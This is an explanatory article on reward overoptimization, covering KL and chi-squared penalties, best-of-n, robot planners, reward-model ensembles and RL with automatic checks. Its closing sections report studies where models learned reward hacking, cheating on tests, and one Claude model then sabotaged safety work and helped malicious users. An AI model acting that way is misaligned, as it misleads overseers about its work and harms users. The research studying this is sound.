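Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without first training a reward model. Its formula includes a KL penalty through the logarithm of the density ratio r. In 2024, Huang and colleagues replaced log r with r + log r, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They kept the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra behind DPO.

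If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, a KL penalty allows density ratios of up to about 22,000. With the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11.

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy the designers might have wanted. If the other policy has a coverage coefficient of C and people have made n comparisons, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to √(C/n), provided β is well chosen, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. Without the chi-squared term, the bound depends on the worst-covered policy that training might produce, even if a well-covered one would be good enough.

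The proof assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer over another depends only on the difference in reward, that the language model can represent the optimal policy, and that the rewards implied by its probabilities are bounded. The bound it proves also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Under these assumptions, human comparisons make the implied rewards accurate on average for the base policy's answers. The error can grow as the policy moves away from the base policy, but at most in proportion to the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and the penalty is meant to offset this growth.

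Huang and colleagues use an example to show why KL divergence is too weak. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are mediocre, with a reward of 0.5. One answer in 2,000 is excellent, with a reward of 1, another one in 2,000 is bad, and the rest are worthless. In 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14 percent chance that neither the excellent answer nor the bad one appears. There is then no data to tell them apart, so training may give the bad answer a reward of 1 and the excellent one a reward of 0.

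With β = 0.05, the optimal policy under a KL penalty then gives the bad answer 96 percent of the time. Under the combined penalty, the optimal policy gives the bad answer 0.5 percent of the time and the mediocre answer in nearly all other cases. A stronger KL penalty makes the bad answer rarer but leaves more probability on the worthless ones. Even with the best β for the KL penalty, the policy gives the mediocre answer only about 94 percent of the time.

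In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the language model GPT-4o judged how often each method beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Combined penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and the combined penalty performed about equally well at DPO's usual settings (first row). DPO performed much worse when the penalty was weak or training went on too long, and the combined penalty mostly did not. But the combined penalty is stronger at the same β, and it kept the policy closer to the base policy in KL divergence. The experiment therefore shows that the combined penalty is easier to tune, but not that its best results are better.

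### Why best-of-n gets worse

The same reasoning applies to best-of-n sampling. Its density ratio is at most n, so its chi-squared divergence is at most n − 1. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy is ε, the average error of the selected answer can be as large as about ε√n.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used this to limit how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

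$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the draws. The second term grows because selection increasingly favours errors. In some problems, the harm provably grows this fast. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the best n is about 34, which gives a shortfall of about 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for the best possible method. If the comparison policy's density ratio has a low cap, a well-chosen n brings best-of-n close to the best possible result. These are worst cases, so the theory can explain a decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured but can't predict when it will start for a particular reward model.

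To avoid the decline, Huang and colleagues designed a method called inference-time pessimism, which samples from the chi-squared policy without any training:

1. Draw n answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which max(0, (U − λ)/β) averages 1 over these answers.
3. Go through the answers in order, accept each with a probability proportional to this quantity, and return the first one accepted.

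In best-of-n, drawing more answers also means optimizing harder. Here β sets the optimization strength, and more draws only make the sampling more accurate, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. For β = 0.1, the method needs on the order of 10 draws, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way could take about 22,000.

They tested both methods with 8,192 draws. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, relative to the base policy.

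| Language model | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral 7B | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral 7B | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism prevented the losses with OASST, the smallest reward model, but lost a good part of Mistral's gain with the much larger ARMO-RM. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept n fixed. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally. They suggest this is because each answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n should do nearly as well in such cases. They left harder tests, such as grading whole proofs, to future work.

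### Robot planners

A robot can plan by simulating many action sequences and favouring those with a high predicted reward. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens when the robot has learned that reward from human preferences.

Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner adds random noise to the cloned policy's plan to produce 256 variants, usually 20 actions long. It scores them with the reward model and carries out the first action of their weighted average. The weights are proportional to e^(U/β), as in the optimal policy under a KL penalty, so a lower β means stronger optimization. In the main experiments the planner had a perfect simulator, so that errors in predicting physics could not explain a failure.

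All the tasks were simulated. The cheetah and hopper are running and hopping robots with reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers. In the other tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate. The reward models for these were trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons, except in one version of the drawer task, which used 300 comparisons that an author made without knowing the true returns. The table shows the average true return.

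| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
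| Chi-squared weights, automatic β | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Harder search cut true return by up to 76 percent. The planner did worst on the drawer with human labels, opening it in 0 of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10. In a recorded run, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it. With the true reward, the same search opened the drawer every time. The hopper is a partial exception, because hard search hurt it even with the true reward. It often fell over later than the planner's 20-step horizon.

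Search helped the arm open a window however many labels the reward model had. With 2,000 synthetic comparisons, search also stopped hurting performance on the drawer task, but not on the plate task. The decline doesn't depend on the perfect simulator, since Bakshi and Bose also found it on the cheetah and drawer tasks when the planner used a learned model of the physics.

Ordinary checks did not reveal the problem. The reward model trained on human labels agreed with 97 percent of the held-out comparisons, the highest of any model Bakshi and Bose trained. The problem seems to lie in the 55 of its 300 pairs that the author could not tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose instead ordered every pair by true return, but never when they kept only the pairs the author had decided and ordered those correctly. The planner compares very similar plans, so the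 pairs that are hardest to tell apart matter most.

How well the reward model ranks the planner's own proposals does matter. For the drawer with 500 synthetic labels, held-out accuracy was 88 percent, but the correlation with true return among the proposals was only 0.07. Bakshi and Bose derived a formula that uses this correlation to predict how quickly true return initially changes with the square root of KL divergence. It matched their measurements to within 6 percent in 11 of 13 settings. At larger divergences, the results roughly followed the curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n in language models.

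### When a planner should stop searching

If the error's standard deviation across the proposals is σ, the true gain is at least ΔU − σ√χ². By the same inequality, the proxy gain ΔU is at most σ_U√χ², where σ_U is the standard deviation of the scores, so the guaranteed gain is at most (σ_U − σ)√χ². If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, no way of weighting the proposals can guarantee an improvement.

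Below that point, Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from chi-squared weights with β chosen so that β√χ² = σ. Taking the top proposal is much riskier. With 256 proposals, it makes √χ² about 16. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top score is on average only about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the guarantee is lost when the spread of the errors exceeds about 18 percent of the spread of the scores.

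A real planner doesn't know σ. The calibrated rule in the table estimates it from the share of 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals that the reward model ranks correctly. A share of 75 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, and at 50 percent the planner stops searching.

No fix was best on every task. Chi-squared weights with an automatic β did best on the cheetah but failed on the drawer with human labels. A penalty for disagreement among five reward models fixed the failure on the drawer with synthetic labels but not the one on the plate. The calibrated rule was the safest, because it succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate and kept 86 to 94 percent of the cloned policy's return. Still, the robot would have done better on those two tasks without planning. The rule clearly beat the cloned policy only on the hopper.

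Collecting better data helped most. When Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 synthetic labels on the planner's own behaviour, hard search on the drawer scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

The calibration also depends on who ranks the pairs, because a person who shares the reward model's mistakes can't reveal them. Bakshi and Bose ranked most of the 100 pairs by true return, which nobody could do for a real robot. When the author who had labelled the training data ranked them instead, the rule relied too much on the reward model, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10.

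Their results also raise doubts about how much the choice of divergence matters. At the same KL divergence, chi-squared weights and exponential weights led to similar true returns. Chi-squared weights helped mainly by keeping the KL divergence smaller.

### A tighter result or the same one?

Bakshi and Bose call their mathematics elementary. They say their new contribution is to bound the error on the planner's own proposals, where held-out accuracy is a poor guide, and to follow that error's effects as the robot acts and replans. This is a fair description. The basic inequality was in statistics by the early 1950s, as part of the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound on how precise an estimate can be.

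Bakshi and Bose present their bound, which has χ² under the square root, as a tightening of the one in the two papers by Huang and colleagues, which has 1 + χ². The difference is small for a policy that moves far, but for one that hardly moves, the older bound still allows a large gap while theirs shrinks to zero. On this point, though, they repeated an existing result. The proof in *Correlated Proxies* already had χ² alone, and the paper recommends a penalty of σ_U√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the quantity the calibrated rule uses. Bakshi and Bose, who used Anthropic's Claude for the literature search and the derivations, cite that paper for its definition of reward hacking and as theory about regularization, but they don't mention that the formulas match.

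Bakshi and Bose did add the exact best weights and a condition for when to search at all. Laidlaw and colleagues had shown that in some environments their own bound can't guarantee any improvement, even when a better policy exists. Bakshi and Bose proved that, for a single decision in which the planner can weight its proposals freely, a guaranteed gain is possible exactly when the reward model is positively correlated with the true return.

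The other papers overlap less. The version of *Correlated Proxies* that contains the chi-squared theorem cites both Taylor's quantilizers and Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper, and explains how its setting differs from theirs. Huang and colleagues credit earlier work on offline reinforcement learning for the idea of a chi-squared penalty. They contributed a guarantee for a method that developers can run on a language model. Their 2025 paper builds on that guarantee and adds limits that no method can beat. It cites neither Taylor nor *Correlated Proxies*, although best-of-n satisfies Taylor's bound. None of the four papers mentions the similar divergences that finance researchers proposed in 2014 for heavy-tailed losses.

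## Distrusting the reward model where it is uncertain

A distance penalty lowers the score of an unusual answer, however strong the evidence that the answer is good. Other fixes lower an answer's score only where the reward model may be wrong about it. This idea comes from research on business decisions and predates language models.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company compares ten projects, each worth exactly 50 points. Its estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 65, so the chosen project will usually disappoint even though no estimate was biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Best-of-10 sampling has the same problem, with answers instead of projects.

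The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options and weakens when some are clearly better than others. With three equally good options, the one with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average falls to 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

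Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the company believed before the analysis. When values and errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the formula that Gao and colleagues later used for reward models. If projects of this kind are worth 50 points on average with a standard deviation of 5, the corrected value is only a fifth as far from 50 as the original estimate. Among ten such projects, the highest estimate is 67.2 on average. The correction lowers it to 53.4, which is also the average true value of the project with that estimate.

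When all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction changes what the company expects but not what it chooses. A comment on Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) shows how the choice can change when they are not. One box has an exact label of 50 coins. Nine others each hold 45 but have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. If boxes usually hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the corrected value of the box marked 60 is about 49, so the box with the exact label is the better choice.

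Other commenters asked where the prior should come from and whether the corrected estimates might also be wrong. Reward models have the same problem, because nobody knows in advance how widely their errors vary on answers unlike the training data.

The curse was itself discovered independently more than once. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls publishing much the same idea in 2007 with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, also with a Bayesian correction. Gelman considers Smith and Winkler's paper better but thinks each paper contained material the other lacked. In almost 20 years, other researchers have cited the 2007 paper three times.

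### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied similar reasoning to rewards that people write by hand. An engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and never considers lava. The reward is therefore unreliable for lava, and a robot that optimizes it as written may drive into the lava.

Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the engineer probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, M. If R is a possible true reward and U is the written one,

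$$P(U \mid R) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{robot optimizes } U \text{ in } M]\right)$$

A larger β means more confidence in the engineer. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training environment has no lava, a reward of −10 for lava fits the evidence as well as a reward of +1. The robot samples several plausible rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case score across them, so it avoids lava.

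In a simulated grid with 5 percent lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also did so when it had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings. The advantage was smaller when the engineer's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Adding a constant to a reward can change which option looks safest in the worst case, so the method needs a reference point to count as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and the robot's average behaviour in the training environment worked best. This method therefore also relies on something close to a base policy.

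"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. The paper also assumes that the engineer's mistakes are independent of one another, which rules out systematic bias.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite neither Smith and Winkler nor Taylor's work on quantilizers. They may still have known of the optimizer's curse, since Stuart Russell, a co-author, also co-wrote a well-known AI textbook whose 2009 edition explains it. They do cite Rockafellar and Uryasev on conditional value at risk, the finance research that writers on quantilization had missed.

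### Pessimism with a fixed set of data

Offline reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because the system can't test an action that looks good. A common response, called pessimism, is to subtract an estimate of the possible error from the predicted reward.

The benefit follows from a short argument. Suppose u(y) is at least as large as the proxy's error on answer y, in either direction. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the average of U − u, and let π be any other policy. Then

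$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U-u] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U-u] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$$

How far the pessimistic policy can fall short of π therefore depends only on the uncertainty about π's own answers. If the reward model's errors are at most 0.5 on a good policy's familiar answers, the shortfall is at most 1, even if errors elsewhere reach 20. An optimizer that ignores uncertainty could fall short by 20.5, because it may choose the answers with the largest errors.

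The guarantee depends on how accurate u is. In language-model training, the usual way to estimate u is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of several reward models in the 2017 paper that introduced modern RLHF. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues made the first systematic test of whether ensembles prevent overoptimization in language models. They compared the average score with two pessimistic alternatives: the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

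The invented scores below show how these rules differ, with half the variance as the penalty.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 16 | 6.4 | 4 | −5.1 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 9, 8, 9, 10, 9 | 9.0 | 8 | 8.8 |

The average prefers the first exploit to the good answer, while both pessimistic rules reject it. All three rules prefer the second exploit.

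Coste and colleagues used the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues and reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. The five reward models in each ensemble differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data.

With best-of-n, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 samples, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean and about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

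Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same lowest-score rule to plan routes, but generated the possible rewards differently. Coste and colleagues, whose contribution was the measurement, credit optimization textbooks for the rule and offline reinforcement learning for the variance penalty. They cite neither inverse reward design nor the optimizer's curse.

An earlier result was less encouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) checked whether reward models disagree most where they are most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model.

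### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this suspicion by pretraining five language models with different random seeds and turning each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

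Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n beat the base policy 90.0 percent of the time with an ensemble from different runs, 87.3 percent with an ensemble from one run and 85.3 percent with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries. A separate language model that was not trained on this data detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the larger reward model shared some of the ensemble's errors.

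Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent five exploits. A chatbot trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of those in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

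Some arithmetic shows why adding models doesn't solve this. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part S and an independent part E. The average of k models has an error with variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E)}{k}$$

If the shared and independent parts of the error each have a variance of 1, averaging five models reduces the total from 2 to 1.2, and no number of models can reduce it below 1. Disagreement between the models reveals only the independent part. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization leads.

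Eisenstein and colleagues describe the work of Coste and colleagues as concurrent. They used human labels and reached a more negative conclusion. The difference in labels may explain part of the disagreement. Human raters who slightly prefer longer summaries create a pattern that every model can learn, whereas randomly reversed labels do not. Eisenstein and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving, but not inverse reward design or the optimizer's curse.

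### Averaging the models themselves

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the models' weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, into a single reward model. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained network, because averaging good networks that started from different ones usually produces a network that performs badly.

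In their main experiment, they trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred its summaries to those of a model trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time. The same AI system had labelled the training data, so mistakes in the labels wouldn't show up in this result. To limit computation, the ordinary ensemble used for comparison had only two members, but averaging the weights of just two models still outperformed it. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline in quality but didn't raise peak quality.

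Ramé and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. The feature's influence is proportional to p when the models' predictions are averaged, but to p² when their weights are averaged, because the feature must survive in both layers. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20 percent of its influence under prediction averaging and 4 percent under weight averaging. This fits their finding that weight averaging memorized fewer wrong labels. But a mistake that every run learns, such as a preference for long summaries, keeps all its influence under both methods.

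Unlike most work in this family, this paper builds explicitly on its predecessors, presenting weight averaging as a form of ensemble that needs less compute and explaining where the two differ.

### Have later methods solved this?

Much of the later work has reduced the resources ensembles need by having their members share more parameters. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten output layers to one network, so only 20,480 parameters differ among the ten members and storage falls from about 90 gigabytes to 9.

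These designs save a lot of computation, but the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that they should be worse at exposing shared mistakes. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a comparison that supports this. Ensembles whose members had separate small adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers.

The problem persisted in 2026, when Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five reward models used in robot planning understated the models' true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Their models were small networks, so the exact factor may not apply to chatbots. None of these later papers shows an ensemble detecting a mistake that all its members make, and the arithmetic above implies that disagreement alone cannot detect one.

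### A distance penalty is also a worst case

The two families of remedies have more in common than their separate literatures suggest. A policy with a KL penalty maximizes its reward under the worst of a certain set of possible errors. As before, the true value V is the proxy U minus an error X. Suppose the designers consider any error possible for which e^(X/β) averages at most 1 under the base policy. For every such error, and with r as the density ratio,

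$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]}{\beta} - D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{e^{X/\beta}}{r}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{e^{X/\beta}}{r}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{X/\beta}\right] \le 0$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The average error is therefore at most β times the KL divergence, and the error X = β log r reaches this limit. It follows that

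$$\min_X\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U - X] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The left side is pessimism about the reward, and the right side is the usual objective with a KL penalty.

Other assumptions about the error lead to other distance measures. Bakshi and Bose proved the chi-squared case in the table, and the last row follows from Taylor's argument for quantilizers. The two right-hand columns use the earlier examples of an exploit that rises from 10 to 50 percent and one that rises from one in a million to 5 percent, with β, σ and k set to 1.

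| Errors considered possible under the base policy | Worst-case loss | Familiar exploit | Very rare exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(X/β) averages at most 1 | β × KL divergence | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Standard deviation of at most σ | σ × √χ² | 1.33 | 50 |
| Never negative, averages at most k | k × largest density ratio | 5 | 50,000 |

This also explains why a KL penalty can fail on rare exploits. Under the first assumption, the proxy overrates an answer with base probability p by at most β log(1/p), which is 6.9 points for a one-in-a-thousand answer when β = 1. The harmful answer in the earlier example mistakenly scored 10. If it was no better than the others, the proxy overrated it by at least 9 points, which is a larger error than the penalty accounts for.

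Ortega and Lee proved the connection for KL divergence and single decisions in 2014, a year before Taylor proposed quantilizers. Three papers extended it in 2021. Eysenbach and Levine covered entropy, which corresponds to a uniform base policy. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka) covered a general class of penalties. Derman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, deriving a penalty from a set of possible rewards.

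*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) brought these results together and calculated the worst-case reward for KL divergence and the α-divergences. It also showed that a stronger penalty protects against more errors, although plots in Eysenbach and Levine's paper had seemed to suggest the opposite. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues cite any of these proofs, even though both combine pessimism about the reward with a KL penalty.

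The families overlap only partly, because a distance penalty depends on an answer's probability under the base policy, not on its content. Every member of an ensemble can correctly give a high score to an unusual answer, such as a short correct proof, that a distance penalty discourages. Combining the two helps when each catches exploits that the other misses, but some exploits get past both. If a chatbot's base policy writes lists 8 percent of the time, raising the share to 50 percent takes only about 0.6 nats of KL divergence, and every model in the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested would have rewarded the increase.

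## Training on automatic checks, where the KL penalty was dropped

When a program can check the answers to a task, developers can train a model on the results of those checks instead of a reward model's scores, which avoids the mistakes that reward models share. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In a common recipe, the model attempts each problem many times. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares it with the rest of the group:

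$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If 8 of 32 attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is 5.57. A rare success therefore strongly influences training, whether the model solved the task or exploited a flaw in the check.

### Why developers removed the penalty

The best-known version of this recipe originally included a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that by 2025 the developers of open models such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo were leaving it out. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes removing it from the training of a 744-billion-parameter model "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert writes that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy.

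In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to complete tasks by typing terminal commands. Their training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. According to Lambert, a co-author, a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. The team got more stable training from larger groups of attempts, higher numerical precision in one part of the model and more reliable test environments.

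Long answers are one reason a KL penalty can hold back learning. Suppose a recipe sums the penalty over a whole attempt, and the model diverges from the base policy by only 0.001 nats per token. Over 30,000 tokens, the divergence adds up to 30 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 1.5 points, more than the one point for a correct answer.

Developers still limit how far a model can move, but many now measure the distance from the model that generated the attempts instead of the base policy. One program usually generates the attempts and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The attempts may also come from a slightly older version of the model. GLM-5's training for reasoning ignores tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, and Ivison and colleagues use a similar rule. Lambert says that instability in their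 runs was absent below 5 turns of interaction and increased beyond 10, so they needed to fix this mismatch, not the distance from the base policy.

This kind of limit compares the model with a recent version of itself, so small changes can accumulate, as they do when developers reset the reference model for a KL penalty. A probability that grows by 25% with each update is about a million times larger after 62 updates.

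GLM-5's training uses KL divergence again at the end, but for a different purpose. Several stages of reinforcement learning had eroded skills from earlier stages, so the developers trained the final model toward earlier checkpoints, using the logarithm of the probability ratio as the advantage. On average, this advantage equals the negative of the KL divergence from those checkpoints. But some of the checkpoints had already been through reinforcement learning, so any exploits they had learned could survive in the final model.

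### Are checks harder to exploit?

Lambert says verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, and the mathematics partly supports this. A pass-or-fail check can overrate an answer by at most one point, so it can't produce the extreme scores that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

When the reward is pass or fail, the optimal policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. As the penalty's weight β shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches the base policy restricted to passing answers. That limit is a quantilizer with q equal to the base policy's pass rate. Of all policies that always pass, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy.

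In the earlier reward-model example, the probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.1 percent in the base policy to over 89 percent. With a pass-or-fail check, the result depends on how often the base policy also finds an honest solution.

| Task | Honest solutions, base policy | Exploits, base policy | Exploits among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
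| Very hard | 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0.1% | 100% |

At the optimum, a KL penalty affects how often the model fails the check, but the share of its passing answers that are exploits is the same for every β. The quality of the tasks matters much more. If a task is impossible because its tests contradict its instructions, exploits are the only behaviour that training can reward.

Flawed tasks can be very common. Ivison and colleagues had one language model generate thousands of terminal tasks and another judge them. By that model's judgment, 76.4 percent had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9 percent gave away the answer in the agent's starting files. The team then had the same model repair the tasks and kept 13,565 of them. These percentages are based on a language model's judgments of AI-written tasks, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

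Repairing the tasks improved training. A 9-billion-parameter model solved 49.4 percent of the tasks in one terminal benchmark before training, 59.8 percent after training on the unrepaired tasks and 65.6 percent after training on the repaired ones. On a harder benchmark, the gain from repair was only 2.3 points, within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues think repair helped because it left the model fewer shortcuts.

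### Does training stay near the base policy anyway?

Another argument for dropping the penalty is that reinforcement learning hardly needs it. In *RL's Razor* (2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one with a small KL divergence from the original model. Lambert attributes this to the model learning from its own attempts, which are by definition things it already sometimes does. The paper also found that this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much models forgot about earlier tasks.

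An earlier experiment showed a similar contrast. Researchers trained models to navigate with directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, whereas training on example answers cut it to 1.3 percent.

These results are about forgetting and generalization, and they say little about exploits. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, averaging over the outputs of the original model:

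$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

This measure is good for studying forgetting because it is large when the new model stops doing things the original did. But it rises very little when the model picks up new behaviour, so a model with a low value may still have learned to cheat. If an exploit goes from one in a million answers to one in twenty, for example, the divergence is only 0.05 nats, about a tenth of the figure in the usual direction.

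### Reward hacking under automatic checks

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained Claude model synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in production environments where cheating could pass the checks. Once the model began to cheat, it scored worse on all six evaluations of misaligned behaviour. It sabotaged safety work and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either.

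*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, training on more varied safety examples, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, the last of these cut misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, though the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time. The study shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it arises by itself, because the researchers had taught the model about the exploits.

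In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They used programming problems so hard that a strong model solved about 5 percent of them. In one version they described the exploits in the prompt and told the model not to use them. They trained each model with no KL penalty and with penalties of β = 0.005 and β = 0.02. All four learned to cheat under most of these settings.

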